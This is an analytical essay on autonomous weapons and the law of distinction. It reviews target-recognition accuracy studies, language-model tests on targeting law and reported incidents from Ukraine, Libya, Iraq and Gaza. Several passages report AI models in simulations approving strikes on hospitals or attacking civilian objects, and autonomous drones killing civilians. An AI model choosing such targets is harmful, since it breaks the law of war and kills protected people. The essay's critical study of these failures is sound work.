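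Above all, a threshold allows only two choices, firing or holding fire, but the law also requires the attacker to seek more information where feasible. Under the ICRC guidance, this duty comes before the presumption, which applies only to any doubt that remains afterward.

Looking again can be the best choice even when the score is high enough to fire. Suppose C is nine times A and the probability that the target is lawful is 0.92, just above the threshold. Striking immediately has an expected value of 0.92A − 0.72A, or 0.2A. If another look would settle the question, waiting has an expected value of 0.92A times the chance that a fighter would still be there. Waiting is therefore better unless the chance of escape is above about 78%, assuming the delay puts nobody else in danger.

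New Zealand's manual, which Sari cites, instructs commanders to consider what reconnaissance is available and how much risk their forces would face in gathering more information. A drone has no crew on board, so that risk is a weaker reason not to look again, although the drone may run short of fuel or be shot down. Norway's manual requires attackers to identify a person again if they lose sight of him. A weapon could follow similar instructions, but another look helps only if it can provide new information. Another pass with the same camera may not show why a man is digging beside a road.

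## How well do machines recognise targets?

Automatic target recognition is software that detects and classifies possible targets in sensor data. Its published scores range from above 99% to below 10%. Much of the difference comes from test conditions, because software that identifies vehicles almost perfectly in familiar surroundings can fail badly in a new place or from a new angle. People are harder to recognise than vehicles. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public test of whether software can tell a combatant from a civilian.

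Matching radar signals should be among the easiest recognition tasks, because a radar-seeking weapon such as the Harpy doesn't have to interpret a target's appearance. But outsiders can't easily measure how often the matching goes wrong, because armed forces keep their libraries of enemy signals secret. Much more information is public about how well machines recognise vehicles.

### Vehicles in radar images

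Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes, so aircraft can use it at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, researchers have mostly tested vehicle recognition in such pictures on MSTAR, a public collection showing ten types of military vehicle. The usual test is easy because a neural network learns from pictures taken at one downward angle, then has to name the vehicles in pictures taken at an angle only two degrees different.

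In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) measured 99.1% accuracy on this test with a modern network. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every picture, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and trained and tested the network again. It still identified the right vehicle type 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so the ground must differ from one vehicle type to the next. Outsiders cannot tell why, because some details of how the military collected the pictures are not public. Other researchers had pointed out the problem by 2005, but MSTAR remained the main benchmark.

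A network that has learned to recognise the field along with the tank should do worse when the tank is somewhere else. Shaya tested this on a newer collection of pictures of 40 types of civilian vehicle. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper that introduced the collection, describes several features that make it harder than older ones, including off-centre vehicles and varied scenes where other objects may partly hide them. Shaya's network learned from pictures of two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, then had to identify the same types of vehicle at a factory, in a town and in woodland.

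| Part of the picture available to the network | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Ground only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

When Shaya hid the ground, the network's accuracy in the new scenes rose by 8 points, so the ground explains only a small part of the fall from 96.8% to 22.8%. Even the network that had only ever been given the vehicle lost 64 points. Its pictures still included a margin of ground around each vehicle, which may account for some of this loss. The rest probably comes from nearby walls and trees, which can hide parts of a vehicle or change its echoes.

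More training on radar images did not solve the problem. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a model first trained on about 180,000 varied radar images. Its accuracy in the new scenes was only 16.8%. On MSTAR it matched the other network's 99.1%, but it still scored 79.2% with the vehicle blanked out, so it relied even more on the ground around the vehicle. A buyer comparing only the models' MSTAR scores would not have noticed this difference.

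Shaya also varied how steeply the radar looked down, while keeping the number of training pictures the same. The network was right 83% to 89% of the time at an angle it had trained on. When the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, average accuracy was 57%. It fell to 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

The US Air Force described a similar failure in 2021. An experimental program had learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed it at a slant. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test does not show which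 change contributed most to the failure. Shaya's results suggest that the angle alone could have caused much of it.

If the 90% figure in the headline is right, the program was also badly calibrated. Setting a confidence threshold would have done little to prevent mistaken strikes.

Gaps in a library of reference pictures can cause errors that are harder to notice. In another of Shaya's experiments, the network had pictures of 30 vehicle types from two angles, 45 degrees apart, but pictures of another 10 types from only one of them. When shown those 10 types from the missing angle, it named them correctly 9.0% of the time and mistook them for one of the other 30 types 89.5% of the time. Accuracy was 22.4% when no type had pictures from that angle, so adding pictures for only 30 types made the results worse for the other 10.

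If an army's library held radar pictures of enemy missile launchers from every angle but of civilian lorries only from low angles, its software might identify a lorry seen from high above as a launcher. This is an inference from the pattern in Shaya's results, since Shaya tested only civilian vehicles. Shaya recommends passing a picture to a human analyst whenever the library has nothing from a similar angle. An autonomous weapon has no analyst, but it can measure its viewing angle and could hold fire in such cases.

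### Vehicles in camera images

For ordinary camera images, software usually draws a box around each object and names it. Researchers score the software by average precision, which combines the share of real objects it finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect detector scores 100%, but a score of 57% does not mean the software found 57% of the targets.

Camouflage lowers this score considerably. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. In tests on seven of those types, it scored 86.6% on vehicles without camouflage and 56.8% on vehicles under real camouflage. Branches and other foliage lowered the score most, to 54.1%, while camouflage that changes a vehicle's surface but leaves its outline visible lowered it least,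 to 75.4%.

Most of these photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles were still easy to see. The main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart, since six of the seven types have tracks, a turret and a gun barrel. The types included the American M1A2 tank and the Russian T-90. A weapon that confused those two could attack its own side, though the mistake would not endanger civilians.

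Stein and colleagues recovered part of the loss by using an AI image editor to add camouflage to some of the training photographs. This raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9% without noticeably worsening detection of the others. Simply drawing black bars across some of the photographs raised it to 62.6%. Developers can therefore prepare software for changes they foresee, but an enemy has good reason to try others.

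Bad weather can also hide parts of a vehicle. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues added artificial rain, snow and solid obstructions to pictures of 18 types of military vehicle. They concluded that training should include pictures of partly hidden vehicles.

Distance is a harder problem. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on new military footage from France and Norway. The footage was unpublished, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it. It contained more than 10,000 marked examples of people and vehicles, some far away or partly hidden by trees.

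The task was easier than Stein's in one respect, because the detectors only had to label each object "person" or "vehicle". Even so, the best overall score was 29.3%. For small objects filmed from the air, no detector scored above 10% on a stricter version of the score, which requires the detector's box to fit the object more closely.

Extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities raised one detector's score on aerial test footage from 17.5% to 27.1%, but lowered its score on ground test footage from 26.9% to 18.9%. All the aerial test footage came from the French site and all the ground test footage from the Norwegian one, where there was snow, so the study cannot show how much the snow lowered the scores.

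These scores underestimate what a well-funded army could achieve, because nobody had trained the detectors on military images. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still essential. They also note that some detections counted as poor only because the box the software drew around a tank left out its gun barrel, which would hardly matter to a soldier checking whether a tank was there. The study is better evidence of what a poorly funded armed group, or an army in a hurry, could achieve by putting a downloaded detector on a drone.

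None of these studies measures how well software tells military vehicles from civilian ones. MSTAR and the photographs used by Stein and colleagues show only military types, while ATRNet-STAR shows only civilian ones. Liezenga and colleagues put tanks and family cars in the same class because their civilian training data contained no tanks. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* is optimistic about software's ability to separate military from civilian vehicles, and may well be right about a tank and a bus in clear view. But a test without civilian vehicles cannot show how often software would mistake a farm trailer piled with hay for a camouflaged howitzer.

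### Project Maven and its human competitors

Military trials could fill some of these gaps, but armed forces publish few results. The best-known figures are for Project Maven, decision-support software that the US military first sent to the Middle East in December 2017 to process video from small reconnaissance drones. After a week, the software could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

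Maven did less well in a comparison published in 2024, identifying objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The earlier test probably used different images and categories, so the results do not show that Maven had become worse.

The comparison is valuable because it scores humans as well as machines, which most studies do not. But neither score separates missed tanks from buses mistaken for tanks, and only the second error endangers civilians. The 84% figure also doesn't measure how often analysts recognise fighters, which nobody knows. When real targets are rare, most detections could be false even at a much higher accuracy.

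Both Maven figures are out of date because object recognition has since improved, but no newer comparison of Maven with analysts appears to be public. The 2026 studies show that a new scene, a new angle or some branches can still greatly reduce the accuracy of recent software.

Many Ukrainian attack drones have automatic terminal guidance, in which a pilot picks a target on a screen and software steers the drone towards it for the last part of the flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link. A high hit rate for these drones shows that the software can keep following whatever the pilot picked, including a civilian car, but not that it can recognise a legitimate target.

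### People, weapons and raised hands

Current software detects people fairly easily when they are close. In the tests by Liezenga and colleagues, large images of people were the only category in which any detector scored above 60% on the stricter measure, and every detector without the extra training scored at least 58% in that category. But people usually appear much smaller from the air.

In the study, an object counts as small if it covers less area than a square of 32 by 32 pixels. If a man 1.8 metres tall is 32 pixels high, each pixel covers nearly 6 centimetres. A rifle about 90 centimetres long would then appear as a line about 16 pixels long and one pixel wide, and so would the handle of a shovel. A better camera or a lower flight would provide more detail, and video adds movement. But the crew and analysts who watched the Uruzgan convoy also had video, and they wrongly agreed that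 they were seeing rifles.

Even a perfect weapon detector would not identify fighters. *HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (2016) describes a remote-controlled ground vehicle and drone whose software labels anyone with a gun a "probable terrorist" and anyone without one a civilian. The software displays a percentage that looks like the probability that the person is a terrorist, but it can only estimate the probability that the person has a gun. Detectors have improved greatly since 2016, but with a better one, this software would still label a farmer with a rifle a probable terrorist and would display a higher percentage.

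Raised hands are a more promising signal because they have a legal meaning of their own. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes the problems of recognising protected symbols, basic signs of surrender and people hors de combat as ranging "from easy to difficult, but not impossible". In its example, which is an easy one, standard software finds the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital.

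*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes that autonomous weapons should recognise surrendering, wounded and unarmed people in drone video, but it reports no test results. Under this proposal, protected people would no longer depend on wearing an emblem, and the attacker would have more of the responsibility for recognising them. The trials that Vestner cites suggest that software can recognise surrender at least under some conditions, but a successful trial does not establish how often the software fails. To decide how far to trust such a system, a commander would need to know how many surrendering people it had missed, at what distance and in what light.

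Research on helping the wounded shows how difficult it is to judge incapacity from video. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps medics decide which casualties need attention first. It combines drone video of people's posture with heart rate, breathing and movement data from body sensors. An army can fit such sensors to its own soldiers but cannot count on data from wounded enemies, so a weapon would have to rely mainly on video, which ATRACT supplements even for medical use.

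### Combatant or civilian?

No public test appears to have directly measured how often software correctly identifies people in images of a conflict as combatants, civilians or people surrendering. This may be because correct labels are hard to obtain.

The closest public experiments involve drones. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion*, Acharya, Goyette and colleagues (2026) put vision-language models, which process text and images, in command of four simulated robots defending an area. Each approaching object came with a picture and had a 70% chance of being a hostile drone, a 15% chance of being a bird and a 15% chance of being a civilian drone. Three models played 80 games each.

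The models almost never attacked birds, sending a defender after one at most once in all 240 games. But they often attacked civilian drones, which looked much like the hostile ones and differed mainly in colour, markings and build. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sent defenders after civilian drones 134 times in its 80 games. The rules of the game imply that only about 25 civilian drones appeared in those games, so the model must have sent defenders after some of the same drones repeatedly, and the 134 is therefore not an error rate.

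All three were small, inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), a study of AI teams defending a perimeter, gives examples in which a low-cost model sent a defender after a civilian camera drone and a near-frontier model left the same drone alone. These are individual examples, so they do not show how often the stronger model would be right.

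The game was also easier than real life because each object had one still picture, which did not get worse with distance or a bad viewing angle. In the game, "civilian" was a type of drone, but under IHL a drone's status also depends on its use. Soldiers often fly ordinary camera drones to find targets for artillery, which makes those drones military objectives even though they look the same as drones flown by civilians.

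### Tests of language models on the law

Several studies test whether language models know the law of targeting. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military documents about the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics. The best two, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, answered 95.4% correctly, and the worst 81.1%. The strongest models were also reliable on questions about positive identification and hostile intent.

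The questions test knowledge of the rules. In one, a strike will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer only restates the general rule on proportionality and precautions, so the model doesn't have to decide whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Similarly, a model could define hostile intent correctly and still be unable to tell whether a man digging beside a road has it.

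A more demanding test, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), requires models to plan an operation. Its 136 scenarios are based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. They include legal problems such as human shields and military targets next to protected buildings. Nine models each recommended a course of action, and the researchers measured how often the recommendations complied with the law.

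| Models | Compliance with the law |
|---|---|
| Three large commercial models | 85.0–92.0% |
| Three large open models | 75.6–82.2% |
| Three small models running on a laptop | 31.0–38.5% |
| The same small models, compressed to save memory | 7.5–14.5% |

The results for the small models matter because a weapon that has lost its radio link can use only the software it carries. Li and colleagues found that these models often approved direct strikes on hospitals or civilian areas, with no mention that these places were protected. Even the compressed versions took 17 to 20 seconds on average to reach a decision, while the researchers considered 5 seconds the limit for urgent tactical use. The tests took place in January and February 2026, so newer small models may score higher.

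The scores also depend on who marked the answers. Three AI models did so by majority vote, using checklists that military lawyers had written for each legal principle. All three were also among the nine models tested, and one of the three, Claude Opus 4.6, had the highest compliance score. The checklists limit how far a model could favour its own answers, but marking by humans or by other models would have been more convincing.

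Li and colleagues conclude that the models broke the law mainly because they failed to recognise that a legal rule applied. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations, attacks on protected sites for 27% and indiscriminate attacks on civilians for 19%. The models made these errors even though they were given a written description of the situation. A weapon would first have to produce that description from its sensor data, and any mistakes in it would add to the legal ones.

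A model that can describe the law correctly may also fail to follow it. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three models act for countries in 90 simulated crises, choosing actions from a catalogue. All three attacked civilian objects. Llama 3.1 did so most, averaging 3.47 such strikes per simulation, while Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90.

The third model was GPT-4o, which shared the top score in the multiple-choice test by Johns and colleagues. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 open requests for help with war crimes, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of the requests, and GPT-4o refused more than 98%.

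GPT-4o could therefore state the rules and refuse obvious requests to break them, yet it chose civilian targets when trying to manage a conflict. It is an old model, and the three studies used different instructions, so the contrast is a poor guide to how today's best models would behave. It does show that a high score on questions about the law is weak evidence that a model will choose lawful targets.

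### Finding a target, naming it and knowing that it is lawful

A claim that a weapon "recognises targets" can refer to different abilities. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) defines the task for radar images as detection, which finds possible targets in a large image, followed by classification, which names their type. Software can be good at one and poor at the other. Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, note that large vision-language models can recognise objects in varied conditions without special training, but struggle to locate them in a scene. The detector that Stein and colleagues tested on camouflaged vehicles found them easily but had difficulty naming them.

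Knowing whether something may lawfully be attacked is a third ability, which the definition does not include. Suppose software finds a vehicle and correctly names it as a T-72 tank. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72s, so the name does not show which army the tank belongs to, or whether it is a burnt-out wreck. If its crew are climbing out with their hands up, an attacker must not target them, even though the tank may still be a military objective.

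If a commander has kept friendly and civilian vehicles out of an area, detecting a tank and identifying it correctly may be almost enough to establish that it is a lawful target. Correctly identifying a person as a "man with a rifle" does not establish that he is a lawful target, and none of the public scores measures how often software would judge that correctly.

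## Which failures have occurred, and which are likely?

An autonomous weapon can kill people it should not because it misidentifies them, because its users set it to search for things they had no right to attack, or because they send it into an area where it treats everyone as hostile. In the last two cases, the software can work exactly as designed. Few cases are public, and it is often unclear what went wrong because a weapon without a radio link sends back no record of what it attacked. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that the lack of operator logs and video makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny.

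### People choose the wrong class of target

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. *The New York Times* reported seven weeks later that one of the drones had been selecting its own target. That drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, scattering shrapnel, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

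The newspaper relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian news outlet, lists their findings. The drone was a Molniya, flying in a group of about six. The Molniyas that the investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and nobody detected radio signals from the group. The wreckage contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its files were unencrypted, so the investigators could open pictures of the terrain, which would help a drone stay on course, and code that showed what kinds of object the drone would attack.

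The investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to this petrol station and that its software was to choose a target there. The developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone never reached the tanks because it failed to fly around a building near the station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

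Not all of this is equally well established.

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A drone attack on the station killed three civilians | Named victims and photographs of the scene | Strong |
| Nobody was steering the drone | No antennas, no radio signals | Fairly strong, but it comes from one side in the war |
| The drone was to select its own target | The onboard computer and its code | Plausible; reporters saw the computers, and Ukrainian experts described the code |
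| It exploded early because a building was in the way | Ukrainian officials' account | Plausible |

The missing antenna shows only that nobody was steering the drone. A missile that uses pictures of the terrain to reach a fixed point needs no antenna either, so the claim that the drone selected its target depends on the code. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones with the same computer inside, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was a Jetson Orin. But the newspaper published no pictures of the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

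Nothing in these accounts suggests that recognition failed. The drone crashed on the way, which is a failure of flight control. Better recognition would have made the attack more dangerous, because if everything had worked, the drone would have flown into propane tanks at a petrol station with people close by and might well have killed more of them.

The more serious error, or crime, was the choice of target. A petrol station is normally a civilian object. It could become a military objective if an army refuelled its vehicles there, but neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions this. Propane tanks look the same whether or not an army uses the station, so the target profile contained no information about military use, which decides whether the attack was lawful. Only the people who launched the drone could have supplied that information.

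The operators selected the petrol station as well as the type of target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, understates their part by asking who intended these deaths when the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". An operator steering the drone by radio towards the station's tanks would have attacked the same civilian object. Autonomy made two differences. Nobody could call off the attack after seeing people there, although an operator willing to blow up a petrol station might not have called it off anyway. Ukrainian forces also could not stop the drone by jamming its radio link (dev.ua, *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia*).

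This weapon may not even count as autonomous. The UN expert group's text excludes weapons when a person has determined the specific target. Russia could argue that its operators did this when they chose the station, while critics could answer that the target was a tank that no human had chosen.

The attack was probably not a one-off. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says Ukraine is also testing drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

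Developers can also build a classifier that has no class for civilians. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, said it had blocked a small group of Russian freelancers who were using Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) describes the project. The developers trained a classifier on captured battlefield footage to sort targets into "friendly" and "enemy", with Russian systems listed as friendly. One of the target classes was "person". The software on board could choose a target and order the detonation without a human, and the planned mission area included front-line cities.

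If those were the only two categories, the software could not classify anyone as a civilian. It would have to label someone carrying shopping home as friendly or as an enemy. The Insider reports no attack with this software. Anthropic could observe what the group wrote with Claude, so that part of the account is fairly reliable. Anthropic could not verify the developers' claim that Russia's defence ministry helped fund them.

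### Everyone in an area counts as hostile

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, disclosed a test held two years earlier near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine. Ten small drones flew to the front in what he called "Terminator mode", searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without human direction. They killed at least two Russian soldiers, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, and destroyed a lorry, according to Toggweiler's *Ukraine*. Kokhanovskyy said "Everything it sees will be killed" and that there was no connection to the drones and no video, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

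The story depends on one man who sells drones and who told it at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) also treats the story as a manufacturer's claim. The drones sent no video, so somebody must have counted the dead afterwards by other means. A count could establish that soldiers had died, but not what they were doing when the drones found them.

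If one of the soldiers had dropped his rifle and raised his hands, the law would have required the drone to leave him alone, even though it could not take him prisoner. The software would have needed to recognise the surrender and hold fire. Kokhanovskyy mentions no such function, and his words suggest that the software had none. No person could have stopped the attack either, because nobody was watching.

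To find a soldier, the drone's software has to pick out his body in a picture, and the same picture may show his raised hands. A defender of the attack could point out that artillery fired at the same field would not have recognised a surrender either, but an artillery shell has no camera. This difference matters because, as Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, the law requires an attacker to recognise only what the available information reveals. An army that has its software look for people but not for signs of surrender is choosing to ignore information it already has. How much the law requires here depends on how reliably software can recognise surrender, which no public test has measured.

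Wood's exception for weapons that cannot hit the same people twice might cover each of the ten drones, but not the group, because a later drone could have hit a man whom an earlier one had wounded. If "everything" was meant literally, the attack would also come close to the forbidden practice of leaving no survivors. However, a salesman's description is weak evidence of what the software would have done.

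Treating a whole area as hostile means assuming that everyone there is a legitimate target instead of identifying fighters. This assumption is safest in a field between two armies, where few civilians remain, and Kokhanovskyy's test seems to have taken place in a similar area. Even there, it is wrong about medics and the wounded, and it is also wrong about civilians as soon as the front moves into a village.

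### The disputed case in Libya

Before the Bakhmut disclosure, the usual example of an autonomous weapon attacking people was the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. A UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that forces loyal to Libya's recognised government had used it a year earlier against the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study for the ICRC's casebook, reprints the key passages, which describe the weapons as programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

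The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 killed anyone by itself. It wrote that drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons had attacked the troops and their convoys, and that the weapons could work without a data link, but not that they had done so. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) makes the same point. A Verge article, which Rešlová also reprints, attributes "significant casualties" among Haftar's forces to these attacks, but in the UN text those words refer to the Pantsir air-defence systems the forces were using.

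The experts The Verge interviewed disagreed. Zachary Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that the drones had selected targets with machine learning, partly because the manufacturer advertises this ability for use against vehicles and people. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could work that way but saw no proof that it had. He noted that the battle also involved howitzers and long-range missiles, so it is hard to tell which weapon killed whom. Kallenborn conceded that a Kargu-2 looks the same from outside whether or not someone is steering it.

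Retreating fighters who have not surrendered are still lawful targets, so even if the drones did choose their own targets, that would not by itself be a failure of distinction. The case is better evidence of how hard such weapons are to investigate than of what they do wrong.

### A profile matches the wrong thing

The best-established failures happened in Iraq in 2003 and involved the Patriot, an American air-defence system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In late March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. On 2 April a Patriot missile shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

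The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, found that the Patriot system had classified one of these aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. According to a British defence ministry report summarised in 2004 by the aviation magazine FlightGlobal, the Tornado was the one classified as an anti-radiation missile. Such a missile would have been heading for the Patriot's own radar, so the crew had reason to think they were the target.

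Most armies identify friendly aircraft by radio. Ground equipment sends a coded signal, and a device on the aircraft replies automatically. The Tornado's device seems to have lost power, although the crew saw no sign of a fault. The ministry also blamed the criteria the Patriot used to classify targets, the rules of engagement, and training. The Defense Science Board found that the identification system had performed "very poorly" throughout the war, as it had in many exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

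The Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq it faced nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

In the board's account, two of the Patriots' eleven targets, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. The other nine were ballistic missiles, and the system destroyed at least eight of them and probably all nine. It performed its main task well but was still dangerous to its own side because real targets were so rare. If there were two million observations, the two shootdowns would be an error rate of one in a million, but friendly aircraft would still be two of the eleven targets.

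In a third incident, one misidentification led to another. A Patriot battery targeted an American F-16, according to FlightGlobal. The F-16's pilot then mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on its radar.

These findings deserve more confidence than anything from Ukraine or Libya, because two governments investigated and blamed their own forces, equipment or procedures. However, the full American report is secret, and the board says it often had too little data to determine the exact causes. The victims were also friendly aircrew, whose loss armies notice at once. A system that made the same error about a civilian car might repeat it many times before anybody checked.

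### Proxies flag civilians, and reviewers defer to the machine

Lavender is an Israeli decision-support system that reportedly picked out people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, for officers to approve as targets. The main account is by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers for the Israeli magazine +972 in 2024. The officers said the software rated people by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, using proxies such as their contacts and how often they changed phones.

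Civilians can easily match proxies of this kind. According to the officers, the software sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. They said the army knew that about 10% of those flagged had been flagged in error. Even so, some officers spent only about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

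The army rejected this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its analysts had to verify independently that each target met the requirements of IHL. Gault (2026) writes in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* that the army itself told journalists it had not vetted the lists thoroughly. That appears to be a mistake, since the admission came from the unnamed officers and the army's official statement contradicts it.

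Both sides therefore accept that the system existed and that it supplied information about suspects. They disagree about what officers did with a name once they had it. Six people with inside knowledge are better evidence than one drone maker, but outsiders cannot check the 10% figure or find out how many units worked this way. The army's calling the system a "database" does not settle the matter either, because an officer can defer to a list whether or not AI produced it.

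The protection a human reviewer provides depends on which errors the review can reveal. Suppose a system lists 1,000 people as targets, and 100 of them are civilians. A reviewer who investigates each case and finds 80 of the errors leaves 20 civilians on the list. If 95 of the civilians are men, a reviewer who checks only whether each target is male removes 5 and leaves 95. In both cases the army could truthfully say that a human had approved every target.

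Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's team on the law of warfare, told Gault that people tend to trust such systems, especially when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry. Soldiers in war are often all three. Producing targets faster makes this tendency worse, because it leaves less time to review each target unless the army adds reviewers.

A reviewer can defer to the system without being careless. If 90% of its suggestions are correct, a reviewer who has just approved nine correct ones has some reason to expect the tenth to be correct too. A wrong suggestion often looks the same as a correct one, because the system listed the civilian for having data that resemble a militant's. To catch the error, the reviewer needs evidence from another source, and finding it takes time.

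The Patriot crews had even less opportunity to disagree with their system. The Defense Science Board found that its operation was "largely automatic" and that the army had trained the crews to trust the software. This approach would make sense in a heavy missile attack, when a crew that stopped to question each warning might die, but with many friendly aircraft overhead, it removed the last safeguard, which was the crew's own judgment.

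The board recommended giving operators more control, but that would help only if they also had better information. The identification equipment was unreliable, and a Patriot unit could be "very much alone", with poor links to other radars and sometimes to its own headquarters. An operator who doubted the system's classification would have had few ways to check it.

### Which other failures are likely?

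Several other failures are likely, judging from tests or simple reasoning, but there is little or no public evidence of them from combat. Nobody has the data to rank them precisely. Those that seem both likely and capable of killing many protected people come first below.

| Failure | Likelihood | Harm to protected people |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Almost certain over long use | High, especially when the fighting moves into towns |
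| One error repeated across identical weapons | Likely once armies field them by the thousand | Potentially the highest |
| Status that changes after launch | Almost certain for weapons that attack people | Usually a few people at a time |
| Deception by the enemy | Almost certain | Mostly wasted weapons, sometimes civilian deaths |
| Fighters imitating protected people | Likely if weapons reliably spare such people | Mostly indirect, but possibly high |

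**Distribution shift** comes first because no army can make wartime conditions match its tests. Tests on vehicles have shown that recognition software loses much of its accuracy in new scenes and at new angles. Some of the resulting errors only let real targets escape, but false positives are dangerous, and they can become more common just as the number of civilians rises.

Suppose a classifier flags 95% of fighters and wrongly flags 2% of civilians. At a front where half the people are fighters, about 98% of the people it flags will be fighters. Suppose the fighting then reaches a town where only 20 in 1,000 people are fighters, and the classifier wrongly flags 6% of civilians because their clothes and tools are unfamiliar. For every 1,000 people, it will flag 19 fighters and about 59 civilians, so about three-quarters of those flagged will be civilians. The smaller share of fighters contributes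 more to this result than the higher error rate, but the two changes tend to occur together.

The Russian freelancers' project could have run into this problem. Captured battlefield footage probably shows far more soldiers and military vehicles than buses or delivery vans, yet the planned mission area included cities. Kallenborn gives the example of software that mistakes a child for a soldier, and says it is an open question how often such errors happen in real use.

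**One error repeated across identical weapons** could do more harm than any other failure here, because it multiplies the harm from the others. Unlike a thousand soldiers, a thousand copies of a program will all make the same mistake if they meet the same conditions.

If 1,000 weapons each have an independent 1% chance of striking civilians, the army should expect about 10 such strikes, and almost never more than 20. If there is instead a 1% chance that a hidden software flaw would make all of them strike civilians, the average is still 10. The two fleets look equally safe on average, but the second has a 99% chance of no such strikes and a 1% chance of 1,000.

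Agreement among identical weapons is also weak evidence. If six drones with the same software all classify a bus as a troop carrier, that is hardly stronger evidence than one drone doing so. The software Anthropic described included a memory shared by the whole swarm, so a wrong label from one drone might have spread to the rest, depending on how they used that memory.

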